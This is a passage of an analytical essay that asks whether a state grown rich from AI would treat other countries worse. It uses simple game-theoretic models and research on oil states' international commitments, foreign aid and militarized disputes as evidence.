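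If AI did reduce the stake to zero, the hegemon might lose interest, or it might behave like a roving bandit and take whatever was worth taking. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht in 2026, writes of countries "waiting to be either annexed or discarded." The model covers only the discarded countries, because the worst the state can do in it is make no effort.

The hegemon would annex a country only if it wanted something there that it could use without the local people's cooperation, such as minerals or land for power plants. Robots could make that easier, because conquerors have usually needed people to work the mines, and those people could strike or run away. An AI-rich hegemon that was short of copper might therefore be more dangerous to a country with copper mines than a hegemon that lacked nothing.

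### What wealth alone would change

The hegemon's own AI income doesn't appear in the formula. If the hegemon became ten times richer at home while still getting a fifth of its partners' output, it would make exactly the same effort. The direct route therefore works only if AI replaces what the hegemon gets from foreigners, or if wealth makes the hegemon care less about losing those benefits.

The second possibility is close to what Mahdavy and Beblawi had in mind. The Omani people could have paid more tax, but a ruler with oil had little use for the extra money. Suppose AI makes a hegemon so rich that it cares only half as much about an additional dollar. If good treatment both brings in and costs money, the benefit and the cost each count half as much, so effort stays at 2.25.

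The result is different if good treatment requires the hegemon to give up some of its freedom, for example by obeying an international court. Greater wealth doesn't reduce that sacrifice. In the model, halving the value of the benefits while leaving the cost at 10 reduces effort from 2.25 to 0.56. A rich hegemon might therefore keep sending aid but refuse to let anyone else judge its conduct, a choice much like the one Qaboos made in Oman.

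AI could also make generosity easier. If it cut the burden of effort to a third, a state that got nothing from its partners and had only a little to fear from them would return to an effort of 2.25. Providing medicines and technical advice might well become that much easier, but giving up a strategic port or a disputed border probably wouldn't.

Fear can have the same effect as a share in the partners' output, as the last row of the table shows. China is currently one source of that fear for the United States. Davidson argues that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them access to advanced AI. This threat raises *h* as long as the United States and China are competing. If the United States won that competition decisively, it could need its allies less and have less to fear from losing them.

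### When would a hegemon keep its word?

The second model is about promises. Suppose a middle power supplies the hegemon with chips in return for access to its best AI. Keeping this deal is worth 10 to the hegemon each round, which might be a year. If the hegemon takes the chips but withholds the AI, it gets 15 that round. The middle power then refuses to deal with it again, and the hegemon is left with its outside option, which is what it can get without the relationship. Here that is 4 a round, perhaps from making worse chips at home.

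Breaking the deal thus gains the hegemon 5 immediately and loses it 6 in every round after that. Its decision depends on how much it cares about the future. If it values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, it does better by keeping its word when

10/(1 − *d*) ≥ 15 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*)

The left side is the value of keeping the deal forever, and the right side is the value of breaking it now. The condition holds when *d* is at least 5/11, or about 0.45. Suppose AI makes it possible to design and make better chips at home, raising the outside option to 9. The hegemon then loses only 1 in each later round after a breach, and *d* has to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. A government that values next year at 0.7 of this one would keep the deal in the first case but break it in the second. If the outside option reached 10, even a very patient government would break the deal.

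As in the first model, wealth alone makes no difference. Adding 100 to every payoff leaves both thresholds unchanged, because they depend on how much better the hegemon does with its partner than without it.

The hegemon's outside option could also rise because the middle power has nowhere else to go. A country that can't do without the hegemon's AI may have to come back after a breach and accept worse terms. The hegemon might then get 9 a round even if it still needed the chips. Moore's London merchants had leverage partly because they could leave. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly argues that even a powerful AI that preys on humans has reason to limit what it takes from them if they can move to a rival AI's domain.

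A US government order in June 2026 showed how exposed other countries already were. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recount that the government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced that it was giving governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos. The government later lifted the restrictions. The episode is weak evidence for the direct route, because the United States still relied on foreign chips and equipment at the time. If anything, it shows that needing other countries doesn't always stop a government from treating them badly. Those countries' leverage may have helped reverse the decision, but the reversal alone doesn't prove that.

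Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that direct deals with Washington tend to be volatile. He cited a technology agreement with the United States that was supposed to bring new data centers to Britain. The Americans brought food safety standards into the negotiations, and OpenAI then backed away from its part of the plan, citing energy prices and copyright rules. Leicht would prefer countries to make deals with AI companies, offering sites and electricity for data centers in return for access to their best models. A company with a lot of computing power abroad would have its own reason to lobby against a cutoff.

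In the model, such data centers lower the hegemon's outside option because it would lose the use of them if it broke the deal. Davidson suggests a harsher version, in which allies could destroy American data centers if the United States withdrew access to its AI. Partners could also lower the outside option by acting together. If every other country also stopped cooperating after a breach, and the outside option fell to 0, the hegemon would keep its word as long as it valued the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

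AI could weaken these deals before it has replaced anything. Suppose a hegemon values the next round at 0.5 times the present one, above the 0.45 needed to keep the original deal. Now add a 20 percent chance in each round that AI will make its partner unnecessary by the next. The hegemon then values the next round at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is too low to keep the deal. It would break its promise while the partner was still useful, because it no longer expected to need the partner for long. A partner that saw this coming would have reason to demand something up front, such as computing power on its own soil, while the hegemon still needed the partner's chips.

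## Do oil-rich states make fewer binding commitments to other states?

A partner that fears the hegemon will break a promise can also ask it for a binding commitment, which an outside body can judge or enforce. A state makes such a commitment when it accepts an international court's jurisdiction or signs a treaty that lets foreign investors take it to arbitration. AI has not yet made any state independent enough to show whether it would stop making these commitments. Oil states have at least had the money to resist them, and two political scientists have tested whether they do.

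### What Ross and Voeten found

In *Oil and International Cooperation* (2016), Michael Ross and Erik Voeten studied how states' international commitments changed as oil made up more of their exports, using data from 1970 to 2006. One measure was the number of "costly" international organizations a state belonged to, meaning those that ask members to give up some freedom of action. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an example, since a member that breaks its rules may face tariffs that the WTO has authorized. Ross and Voeten separately counted memberships in organizations that demand little.

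Another measure is a score out of 100 for how far a state accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of international courts. A state that accepts it agrees in advance that others may bring cases against it, instead of deciding case by case.

Like the better studies of oil and democracy, this one compares each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries can't explain the results.

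The table shows the estimated effect of going from no oil exports to exporting nothing but oil. Few countries change that much, so the last column applies the same estimates to a country where oil rises from 20 to 60 percent of exports.

| Measure | From no oil exports to only oil exports | From 20 to 60 percent of exports |
|---|---|---|
| Memberships in costly organizations (average about 31) | −0.91 | −0.36 |
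| Acceptance of international courts (0 to 100) | −7.3 points | −2.9 points |
| Memberships in organizations that demand little | No effect | No effect |

The effect on memberships is small. Even a country that came to live entirely off oil would belong to about 30 costly organizations instead of 31. Ross and Voeten point out that being a major oil exporter still has more than twice the effect of being a democracy, but this also means that democracy has very little effect on memberships. The effect of oil on courts is larger, at 7.3 points out of 100, but still too small to call a retreat from international law.

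The third row makes some other explanations less likely. If oil states were isolated, or too badly run to keep up with diplomacy, they should also join fewer of the undemanding organizations, but they seem to avoid only the ones that would constrain them. Their best-known organization, the oil exporters' group OPEC, constrains them very little. Colgan finds in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that it has little or no effect on how much oil its members produce.

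Ross also told the political scientist Cullen Hendrix that oil-rich countries are less likely to agree to binding arbitration of investment disputes. Countries that depend more on imported oil tend to cooperate more.

In an article for Good Authority, Ross and Voeten describe a similar analysis for 1970 to 2010, using a broader index of cooperation that combines treaties, memberships, embassies and contributions to peacekeeping. Countries usually score higher as they trade more and become more connected with the rest of the world, but on average this isn't true of countries with at least $100 of oil income per person. Ross and Voeten call this "unbalanced globalization," because other countries depend heavily on these states without having drawn them into the same rules. The results hold after they allow for democracy, so weak accountability at home is probably not the whole explanation,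 although a democracy score measures accountability only roughly.

One weakness of using oil's share of exports is that breaking a commitment can raise it. If a government leaves a trade agreement and its factories lose their foreign customers, oil makes up a larger share of its exports even if it sells no more oil than before. Comparing the country with itself over time doesn't solve this problem, because the broken commitment would still be the cause of the higher oil share.

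### Why oil makes commitments less useful

Governments often accept rules to help their exporters sell abroad. A country that exports shirts runs the risk that its customers will raise tariffs or buy from somebody else, and a trade agreement reduces both risks. An oil exporter faces less risk because importing countries need oil and rarely put high tariffs on crude, so it already has much of what the agreement would give it.

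In their Good Authority article, Ross and Voeten apply this to Russia, which got 70 percent of its export earnings from petroleum in 2012. They expected China and others to buy Russia's gas if Europe stopped. When European buyers turned away during Russia's later war in Ukraine, tankers carried Russian crude to India and China, but much of the gas could not be redirected because the pipelines ran to Europe.

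Governments also accept rules to attract foreign investment. A company can choose among many countries when it builds a factory, and it may avoid one whose government might seize the building. The government can reassure the company by signing an investment treaty, which lets it take disputes to outside arbitrators. An oil company has fewer choices because it has to drill where the oil is, and it may accept a government that has treated other investors badly if the field is rich enough.

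*Natural Resources, Property Rights, and the Domestic Logic of BIT Signing* supports this part of the argument with data on developing countries from 1960 to 2010. Governments with few natural resources were more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties (BITs), and the most likely signers also had middling protection for property. Perhaps a government with very secure property rights doesn't need a treaty to reassure investors, while one with very weak rights would struggle to keep one.

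Oil also reduces the number of people at home who want trade agreements. When a country starts selling a lot of oil, the foreign money coming in raises wages and the value of its currency. If a shirt costs 100 pesos and a dollar buys 10 pesos, a foreign buyer pays $10. If the peso strengthens until a dollar buys only 8, the same shirt costs $12.50, and the buyer may go elsewhere. Economists call this "Dutch disease," after what happened to Dutch manufacturing when the Netherlands began exporting natural gas.

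Harding and Venables's preferred estimate, in *The Implications of Natural Resource Exports for Nonresource Trade*, is that each additional dollar of resource revenue reduces a country's other exports by 74 cents and raises its imports by 23 cents. Manufacturers suffer most, especially in industries that can easily move abroad. These companies would otherwise press their government to secure access to foreign markets. The manufacturers that survive often sell at home and would rather have protection from imports.

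Oil states may also gain less from some agreements, so one that stays out of a trade bloc may just be avoiding a bad deal. VoxEU's *Regional integration and natural resources* describes Venables's argument about blocs of developing countries. An oil-rich member has little besides oil to sell to its partners but buys a lot, and the bloc's tariffs encourage it to buy from them even when an outside supplier is cheaper. Part of its oil income then goes to its neighbors. However, *Regional Integration and Natural Resources* (2012) found this switch to more expensive suppliers in only one of the Middle Eastern and North African agreements it studied, the Pan-Arab Free Trade Area.

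### Norway, Venezuela, Mexico and Indonesia

In 1972, 53.5 percent of Norwegian voters rejected joining the European Community, and in 1994, 52.2 percent rejected joining the European Union. Oil probably had little to do with the first vote, because Norway had only just begun producing it and did not become a net exporter until 1975. Farmers and fishermen feared for their livelihoods, and many other voters didn't want to hand power to Brussels.

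By 1994, oil had made it much safer for Norway to reject EU membership. Sweden and Finland, which had no oil and had just been through deep recessions, both voted to join that year. But Switzerland and Iceland have also stayed out, and they have no oil. Norway had already joined the European Economic Area, which gives its companies access to the European market. In return, it follows most of the market's rules without a vote on them, and an outside court can rule on whether it complies. So even a rich oil exporter accepted a binding commitment when its other industries needed one. Norway, whose strong institutions predate its oil, also accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

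Venezuela fits the theory better. When oil was cheap in the 1990s, it joined the world trade system and ratified the convention that created the World Bank's center for investment arbitration. Oil prices then rose steeply under Hugo Chávez, who became president in 1999. In 2007, his government took majority control of foreign companies' heavy-oil projects. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips left, but Chevron and others accepted the new terms and stayed, much as the argument about foreign investment would predict. In 2012, Venezuela withdrew from the arbitration convention and gave notice that it was leaving the American Convention on Human Rights. Leaving the second convention ended the regional human rights court's jurisdiction over later events in Venezuela.

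Both exits came after Ross and Voeten's data end, so they offer a small independent check on the theory. But Venezuela did not change course when oil prices collapsed in 2014, and in 2017, during a severe economic crisis, Nicolás Maduro's government announced that it would leave the Organization of American States as well. Oil money had made it easier for Chávez to reject outside judges, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to or why Maduro went further after the money was gone.

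Mexico and Indonesia went in the opposite direction when their oil income fell. Mexico became a significant oil exporter in the 1970s. By 1979, it had nearly finished negotiating its entry into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the WTO, but President José López Portillo decided not to join. According to a PBS timeline, the peso was overvalued by then and other exports were suffering, as Dutch disease would predict. A debt crisis followed in 1982, and the price of oil collapsed in 1986. In July 1986, the GATT's governing council approved the terms of Mexico's entry (Raghavan, 1986, *Terms of Mexican Accession to GATT Okayed by Council*).

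During its oil boom, which began in 1973, Indonesia tightened limits on foreign investment and increased protection for its industries. ERIA's *ASEAN@50, Volume 3* traces Indonesia's first steps toward openness to the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s. The average tariff fell from 26 percent in 1986 to 20 percent in 1992, and the incidence of other trade barriers fell from 32 to 5 percent. The government could reverse these cuts at will, so they were not binding commitments. In 1992 Indonesia went further and strongly supported a free trade area for Southeast Asia, according to the Lowy Institute's *Trade protectionism in Indonesia*.

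These two cases show that governments can become more willing to accept rules when they need new customers. But they don't isolate the effect of oil, because countries without oil have also tended to open their economies in a crisis, and Mexico needed help from foreign lenders, who favored reform.

### Is it oil or politics?

Political scientists also explain Mexico's refusal with little reference to oil. *Trade politics in the Third World* attributes it to domestic politics and resentment of American dominance. In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf likewise describe López Portillo as showing independence from the United States. They use the case to argue that countries join the trade system mainly for political reasons.

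Their statistical study covers up to 144 potential members of the GATT and WTO from 1948 to 2014. Democracies applied sooner, as did countries that had more allies among the members or voted more like the United States at the UN. An otherwise average country was 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility if it voted about as Bolivia did during most of the Cold War than if it voted about as Bulgaria did in the early 1980s. Trade with existing members made no consistent difference, although in one check, countries that exported more did apply sooner.

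Davis and Wilf's results cast doubt on the idea that a country's economic needs decide which organizations it joins, but they don't directly contradict Ross and Voeten's because Davis and Wilf did not test oil. Davis and Pratt (2020) later gave politics a smaller role, estimating that it accounts for nearly half of membership decisions in economic institutions. Ross and Voeten's method controls for lasting political differences between countries, but not for changes such as Chávez's break with Washington. If a government turns against the United States just as its oil income rises, it's hard to tell which change led it to leave an organization.

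Membership also depends on whether other states will admit a country. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996, but the United States blocked negotiations from starting until 2005, when it dropped its opposition to encourage talks over Iran's nuclear program. It would be unfair to count Iran as uncooperative for those nine years, though Iran then took another four years to submit the required account of its trade policies. The result on courts is better evidence than the result on memberships because a state can accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction by filing a declaration, without US approval.

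Endrikat (2021) finds that growing resource income may lead autocracies to close their economies and democracies to open them. The autocrat in Endrikat's model wants the taxes an open economy would bring but fears an independent middle class. The finding is about economic policy, not treaties, but it could help explain why Norway and Venezuela behaved so differently.

Diplomatic ties may also matter. Michael (2025), in *When do oil autocracies formally commit to climate change mitigation?*, compared 33 autocracies that export oil or gas. Those that depended more on oil and gas income adopted fewer renewable energy policies between 2005 and 2019. The difference disappeared among countries with many diplomatic ties, which Michael attributes to concern for their reputation. These were domestic policies that no foreign court could enforce, and oil states have another reason to dislike renewable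 energy. Still, the study suggests that a government can care about its standing abroad even when it has no trouble selling its exports.

These studies make Ross and Voeten's finding plausible but don't establish how much of it is due to oil. The results of the investment-treaty study are closest to theirs, and that study covers the commitments that oil states should find easiest to avoid.

### A seller that others can't do without

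The freedom Ross and Voeten describe differs from the hegemon's freedom in the direct route, which comes from not depending on foreigners. Oil exporters still depend on their customers, but they can refuse commitments because those customers need their oil and will keep buying it after a quarrel.

The finding therefore applies better to a hegemon that sells indispensable AI than to a self-sufficient one. If hospitals, banks and armies around the world ran on American models and had no good substitute, other governments would find it hard to stop buying, even if the United States left a court or broke a treaty. They would be like the middle power in the previous section's second model, which has to come back after a breach and accept worse terms. In the meantime, the buyers might become more cooperative, as countries that import a lot of oil seem to be.

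The comparison with oil would be weaker if American AI had a good substitute. Oil exporters also have rivals, but the world can't easily do without their combined output, and a country that stops buying from one has to find the oil elsewhere. A country that could easily switch to an open Chinese model would have more leverage over an American AI company than it has over Saudi Arabia.

A self-sufficient hegemon could avoid binding commitments for a different reason, because it would have no foreign sales to lose. It seems reasonable to expect that it would be at least as reluctant to make commitments as a state whose customers can't leave. This is an inference, though, since every country in Ross and Voeten's data had to trade.

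By these estimates, if AI sales worked exactly like oil exports, the average state would lose less than one of its 31 costly memberships. Predictions that an AI-rich hegemon would abandon international rules altogether therefore depend on AI having a much stronger effect than oil has had.

### Generous with money

Some oil-rich states give a lot of aid. Norway gave 1.03 percent of its national income in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The average for the OECD's group of donors, which includes most rich democracies, was 0.26 percent. Norway also increased its aid slightly that year, while 26 of the 34 donors cut theirs.

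The Gulf states have often given more aid than Western countries relative to their income. The Euro-Gulf Information Centre's *The emerging role of the Gulf countries as international foreign aid donors* describes them as the most generous donors after 1975, a period when Western states gave an average of 0.39 percent of their income. The Gulf Research Center puts the combined aid of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates at 0.8 percent of national income in 2011–2015, against 0.3 percent for OECD countries. About 90 percent of Gulf aid came as grants. These totals are rough because some Arab donors keep part of their giving secret (Shushan and Marcoux 2011, *The Rise (and Decline?) of Arab Aid*).

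Over long periods, Gulf aid has partly followed the oil market. It was high in the boom years of the 1970s, but after nearly two decades of mostly cheap oil, Neumayer (2002) reported that it had fallen significantly. The link is much looser from year to year. When the price of oil halved in 2014, Gulf aid did not shrink, according to the Gulf Research Center. In 2025, Emirati aid rose by 55.5 percent and Qatari aid by 23.4 percent, while Kuwaiti aid fell by 20.3 percent. The price of oil can't easily explain these opposite changes. The OECD attributes much of the Emirati increase to humanitarian aid for Gaza and the West Bank.

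Politics also helps explain which countries receive Arab aid. Neumayer (2003), in *What factors determine the allocation of aid by Arab countries*, found that poorer countries were more likely to receive it, but so were Arab and Islamic countries, those without diplomatic relations with Israel, and those that voted like Saudi Arabia at the UN. Egypt and Iraq alone received about 57 percent of Gulf financial support between 1963 and 2022, according to figures cited in Alhurra's *The GCC's Money Game*. *Arab Foreign Aid* adds that Arab governments have used aid to reward supporters in wartime, and that Western governments have done much the same.

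*The politics of Gulf foreign aid* (2024) argues that Gulf aid began largely as solidarity with other Arab and Muslim nations and has since become a tool for gaining regional influence. If so, the Gulf states still want something from the countries they help. A hegemon that wanted nothing from its neighbors might have less reason to give them aid.

Aid also differs from a binding commitment in that the giver can stop it. In 1990, the Gulf states cut off aid to Jordan and Yemen after both declined to side firmly against Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait, and neither country had a court in which to challenge the decision. Tax-funded donors can do the same. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent in 2025, the largest reduction by any donor in any year on record.

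The Gulf states behave much like the rich hegemon in the previous section's first model, which keeps sending aid but won't let anyone else judge its conduct. Norway shows that a rich oil state can give aid and accept outside judges, but its neighbors had other ways to hold it to its promises. An AI-rich hegemon could offer poorer countries free AI medical advice and tutoring while refusing to sign anything that guaranteed their access. Those countries might be much better off than they are today but still have to be careful about how they voted at the UN, because the hegemon could withdraw that access.

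## Do states with income of their own use force more often?

A hegemon that no longer needed other nations could threaten or invade them, as well as cut off their access to AI. On the indirect route, leaders become freer to do this once they stop depending on their citizens for money. Oil states provide a test, because many of their leaders have had this financial independence for decades. Some have used it to start wars. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, and Libya repeatedly sent troops into Chad. But Kuwait, which had at least as much oil as Libya and plenty of modern weapons, was far less aggressive.

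### Counting disputes

Most research on this question uses a database of militarized interstate disputes from the academic Correlates of War project. These are cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, and they range from warnings and naval maneuvers to full-scale wars. The database also records which states wanted to change the existing situation, for example by moving a border, and some researchers treat those states as the aggressors.

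Researchers then calculate how often states start disputes. Following 20 states for 50 years gives 1,000 "state-years." If those states start 110 disputes in that time, the rate is 0.11 per state-year, or about one dispute per state every nine years.

A rate like this is a poor measure of how much damage a state does. It counts only the start of each dispute, so an eight-year war has the same weight as a border clash that ends in an afternoon. It also leaves out support for rebels abroad. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi backed at least 30 foreign insurgencies, and none of them added to its total.

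### Oil and revolution

*Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan 2010) compares petrostates with other states from 1945 to 2001. Petrostates entered disputes at a rate more than 50 percent higher. They started disputes at a rate 94 percent higher and were defenders in disputes at a rate 30 percent higher. Levi, in *Why Are Oil Producing States Prone To War?*, describes these disputes as wars, but Colgan's count also includes threats and shows of force.

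Colgan argues that oil income has two opposing effects on leaders. One is that, because the government controls the money, a leader can buy weapons and pay off supporters even if the public dislikes his foreign policy. Saddam Hussein gained little from eight years of war with Iran and then lost the war over Kuwait, but he ruled Iraq until a US-led invasion removed him in 2003. As of 2010, Colgan had found no evidence that any petrostate leader had ever lost power because of a foreign adventure.

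But an oil exporter has a lot to lose from a war. Fighting can interrupt its sales, and other countries can freeze its investments abroad, as the United States did to Iran during the hostage crisis. Hugo Chávez threatened to stop selling oil to the United States but did not follow through, probably because he needed the money.

Colgan thought the balance between these two effects depends on what the leader wants. He expected revolutionary leaders to be the most dangerous, because people who win power by force tend to tolerate risk and have often removed anyone who might restrain them. He classed a government as revolutionary if its leader had come to power through armed force or a mass uprising and had then transformed at least three of seven features of the country, such as who owned property or how religion related to the state. Of the 1,076 governments in his data, 84 met this definition.

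The table shows how many disputes Colgan's model predicts a state will start each year if it is average in population, income, number of neighbors and several other respects.

| | Not revolutionary | Revolutionary |
|---|---|---|
| Not a petrostate | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Petrostate | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Oil makes little difference to how often a state starts disputes unless it has a revolutionary government. Petrostates with non-revolutionary governments may start slightly fewer disputes than other states, but when Colgan compares each country with itself over time, the difference could be due to chance. A revolutionary government raises the rate of starting disputes by about half in a country without oil and roughly quadruples it in a petrostate.

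Revolutionary governments were in power for just under 16 percent of the years in both petrostates and other states. If we weight the rates in the table by that share, petrostates would start only about 17 percent more disputes than other states, compared with the raw gap of 94 percent. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from other features of petrostates, such as their region and how many countries they border.

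The result for revolutionary petrostates held up when Colgan dropped important countries such as Iraq and Iran one at a time, but it rests on only 125 state-years, and most petrostates are in the Middle East. Russia does not fit the pattern well. Its revolution in the early 1990s brought in a government that was not especially aggressive, while Vladimir Putin, who did not come to power through a revolution, took the country into wars with Georgia and Ukraine.

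Colgan's findings support only part of the indirect route. Oil money seems to free leaders to act on the aims they already have, and most leaders don't want to start a conflict. By analogy, AI income might change little under a cautious president but make a reckless one much more dangerous.

### Income from other public property

If financial freedom makes leaders more aggressive, other kinds of government income should have the same effect as oil. Colgan tested ten other minerals, including copper and gold, and found no such effect. But only seven state-years in his data combined a revolutionary government with large mineral revenues, which is too few to settle the question. He suggests oil may be different because state-owned companies run most of the industry, which makes the income easier for a leader to control.

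McDonald (2007), in *The Purse Strings of Peace*, tests the idea on public property in general, which can include factories, banks and railways as well as oil fields. He starts from selectorate theory, which explains leaders' actions by whose support they need to stay in power. A government with a large income from its own property can reward those supporters without asking anyone for taxes. McDonald argues that this income strengthens the government's hold on power and gives it more room for an aggressive foreign policy. In his statistical tests, states with more public property were more likely to take part in military conflict.

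Some evidence suggests that taxes make the public less willing to fight. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* describes research by Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps, who found that support for a war falls by around 15 percent when taxes rather than borrowing pay for it. The drop was similar across political parties and types of conflict. This seems to clash with the experiments in Ghana and Uganda, where people cared equally about tax money and oil money. The difference may be that a new war tax is much easier to notice than a value-added tax on soap.

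A tax-funded government can also escape this check by borrowing. The United States cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and borrowed heavily while it fought in Afghanistan and Iraq. Future taxpayers would have to cover the debt, but few voters in 2003 could point to a tax they were paying for the war. AI income would therefore weaken a restraint that American presidents can already avoid, at least while lenders are willing.

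McDonald's correlation could also have other causes. Governments that own a lot of property may be communist or dependent on oil, and either could affect how often they fight. His argument is about property and taxes, so it has different implications for a hegemon that owns its AI systems than for one that taxes private companies for using them. The second government would still depend on the companies, even if it needed little from ordinary taxpayers.

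In "Liberal Economic Institutions and Peace in the Twentieth Century," a chapter of his 2009 book, McDonald adds trade policy to the argument. He predicts that governments with free-trade policies will enter fewer disputes than those that protect their markets. A government that owned its AI systems and had also lost interest in open markets would be at greater risk of conflict for both reasons.

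### When oil is expensive, and when it is cheap

Levi wanted to see how oil prices affect the number of disputes petrostates get into. A price rise gives every petrostate more money at once, without any change in its government. If money emboldens leaders, petrostates should get into more disputes when oil is expensive.

Cullen Hendrix (2017) found that states with income of their own do use force more often. Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil Prices and International Conflict*, found the reverse. In their model, a petrostate starts 0.025 disputes a year (one every 40 years) when the oil price is one standard deviation below its average, and 0.012 (one every 83 years) when it is one standard deviation above. The error ranges are 0.016 to 0.034 at the low price and 0.007 to 0.016 at the high price, so they meet only at 0.016.

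Blankenship and colleagues consider three reasons why cheap oil might lead to more conflict. Petrostates may fight over a shrinking market. A government short of money may want to show rivals that it is still strong, or to distract its own people from their troubles. They find that petrostates are more likely to target one another when prices are low, which gives some support to the first explanation.

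Iraq's two invasions show how hard it is to choose between the studies. Saddam Hussein attacked Iran in 1980, when oil was close to its highest price ever, and oil income seems to have emboldened him. His invasion of Kuwait in 1990 looks like a fight over low oil prices. Oil was cheap, Iraq was deep in debt, and he had accused the Kuwaitis of driving the price down by pumping too much.

Statistics can't easily settle the matter either, because petrostates all face roughly the same world oil price. Observing thirty of them for a year still yields only one price, and there have been only a few long booms and slumps since 1945, so including one more boom could change the result. Wars in oil regions also raise the price, as the Iran–Iraq War did, so high prices may be a result of conflict. The predicted rates in the 2024 study are also several times lower than Colgan's for an ordinary petrostate,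 so the two studies must count or model disputes differently.

States can still go to war when oil is cheap. If something similar were true of AI, a hegemon could become more dangerous when its income from AI was falling, perhaps because rivals had caught up.

### Oil exporters and their protectors

The explanations so far start inside the petrostate, but *Oil, Blood, and Strategy* (de Soysa, Gartzke and Lie, 2011) looks at its customers. Powerful importers such as the United States don't want anyone to conquer oil fields or interrupt supplies, so they protect exporters from attack and tolerate some bad behavior from them. Economists call the result moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when someone else shields them from the consequences.

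This protection has limits, because an exporter that starts a major war or attacks another exporter threatens the oil supply, and its customers may fight against it. In one of the paper's formal models, exporters are most likely to attack when they sell a moderate amount of oil. A powerful customer has no reason to hold back against an exporter that sells very little, and one that sells a great deal has too much to lose by attacking.

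De Soysa and colleagues tested these ideas on pairs of states from the end of the Second World War to 1999. By their estimates, an oil exporter was nearly 50 percent more likely than another state to start a dispute with any given country, though the chance in a single year was well under 1 percent. The difference disappeared when they looked only at disputes in which somebody died. Exporters were also no more likely than other states to start a war.

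They also report that exporters were less often the targets of war, but this result depends on how the model treats pairs of exporters. When the model allows those pairs to behave differently from other pairs, a state without oil is about 77 percent less likely to start a war against an exporter than against another state without oil. Without that allowance, the difference is smaller and could be due to chance.

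Colgan and de Soysa and colleagues agree that oil exporters start more disputes overall, but they define exporters and aggressors differently. Colgan classed states by oil's share of GDP, while de Soysa and colleagues counted states that earn at least a third of their export revenue from oil. Colgan treated the state that wanted to change the status quo as the aggressor, while de Soysa and colleagues used the state that initiated the dispute. These may be different countries if a state that wants a new border provokes its neighbor into acting first. De Soysa and colleagues also did not separate revolutionary governments from the rest, so a few very aggressive exporters could have produced their average.

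The two studies disagree more about serious disputes. Colgan's result barely changed when he counted only cases in which a state used force, but de Soysa and colleagues found nothing unusual about exporters when they counted only disputes in which someone died. Some of this difference could come from uses of force that kill no one, such as a navy seizing a fishing boat.

Oil exporters disagree with the United States in UN votes more than other countries do, yet they are less likely to become its rivals. Customers of a hegemon that sold indispensable AI might similarly tolerate disagreements with it. That would fit Ross and Voeten's finding that oil exporters could refuse outside judges and still sell their oil.

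### Land or markets

Jonathan Markowitz's rent-addiction theory links what states fight for to how they earn their income. A state that depends on oil or other resources can get richer by controlling more land or seabed, so it has a strong reason to want territory. A state that depends on producing goods gains less from land and more from customers, so it cares more about access to distant markets.

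Markowitz (2020), in *Perils of Plenty*, argues that countries already living off oil are keener to seize more of it than countries that lack it. He tested this in the Arctic, where unusually severe melting in 2007 exposed oil and gas that had been much harder to reach. The melting affected all the countries around the Arctic Ocean at once, and none of them had chosen it. He could therefore treat it as a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that works somewhat like a planned test.

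Russia and Norway, which depended heavily on oil and gas, sharply increased their military presence in the Arctic, while the United States, Canada and Denmark did not. In *Arctic Shock*, Markowitz (2023) compares military presence before and after 2007 and concludes that dependence on resource income, not scarcity, explains the difference.

However, five countries is a small sample, and Norway borders Russia, so it may have been reacting to Russian forces as much as to the prospect of gas. Russia was also rebuilding its military in other regions. A larger military presence doesn't have to lead to fighting, either. In 2010, Norway and Russia signed a treaty that divided a disputed area of the Barents Sea roughly in half.

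Norway is still a useful case because it sent more forces north even though its government answers to voters and accepts outside judges. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020) find the same pattern over 200 years in *Productive Pacifists*. States' dependence on income from land predicted competition for territory in 160 versions of their statistical model, in both democracies and autocracies. The paper suggests that conquest has become rarer partly because fewer states now depend on income from land.

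If they are right, even a democratic hegemon whose leaders were accountable at home could be tempted by territory. *Producing Goods and Projecting Power* (Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon 2019) finds that states that rely less on income from land, and more on production, are less likely to fight over territory but more likely to build forces that can operate far away and to use them at greater distances. These results hold after controlling for democracy, economic development, outside threats and geography.

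### Which kind of state would an AI-rich one be?

A country that builds AI models and sells them abroad looks like a producer. Its companies need foreign customers, so Markowitz's theory predicts that the country will care more about keeping markets open than about acquiring land.

AI also needs a lot of land, electricity and metal, but this alone does not make an AI-rich state resemble Russia, because needing copper is different from living off its sale. In Markowitz's Arctic cases, the states without resource income were the ones that held back. This counts against the suggestion, made earlier with the first model, that an AI-rich hegemon short of copper would be especially dangerous to countries with copper mines. However, Markowitz limits his claim to existing conditions, in which a country that needs copper can usually buy it. Whether buying copper would remain cheaper than seizing it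 is a separate question about trade.

AI could also change where a country's income comes from. As an invented example, suppose a machine costs $1,000 to make, with $700 going to labor and design and $300 to energy and materials. If AI cuts the cost of labor and design to $30, energy and materials rise from 30 percent of the total to 91 percent. In the same way, mines and sites for power plants could come to earn a much larger share of a country's income. A state that owned many of them would start to resemble a resource state, including in its interest in land. This is conjecture, and it assumes that AI does not make energy and materials cheaper as quickly as it replaces labor.

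A self-sufficient AI state fits neither type well. It would not need foreign markets, and if it had enough land and minerals at home, it would not need foreign territory. The theory gives no reason to expect such a state to conquer anyone, but the state would also lack the producer's reason for keeping trade routes open and customers content.

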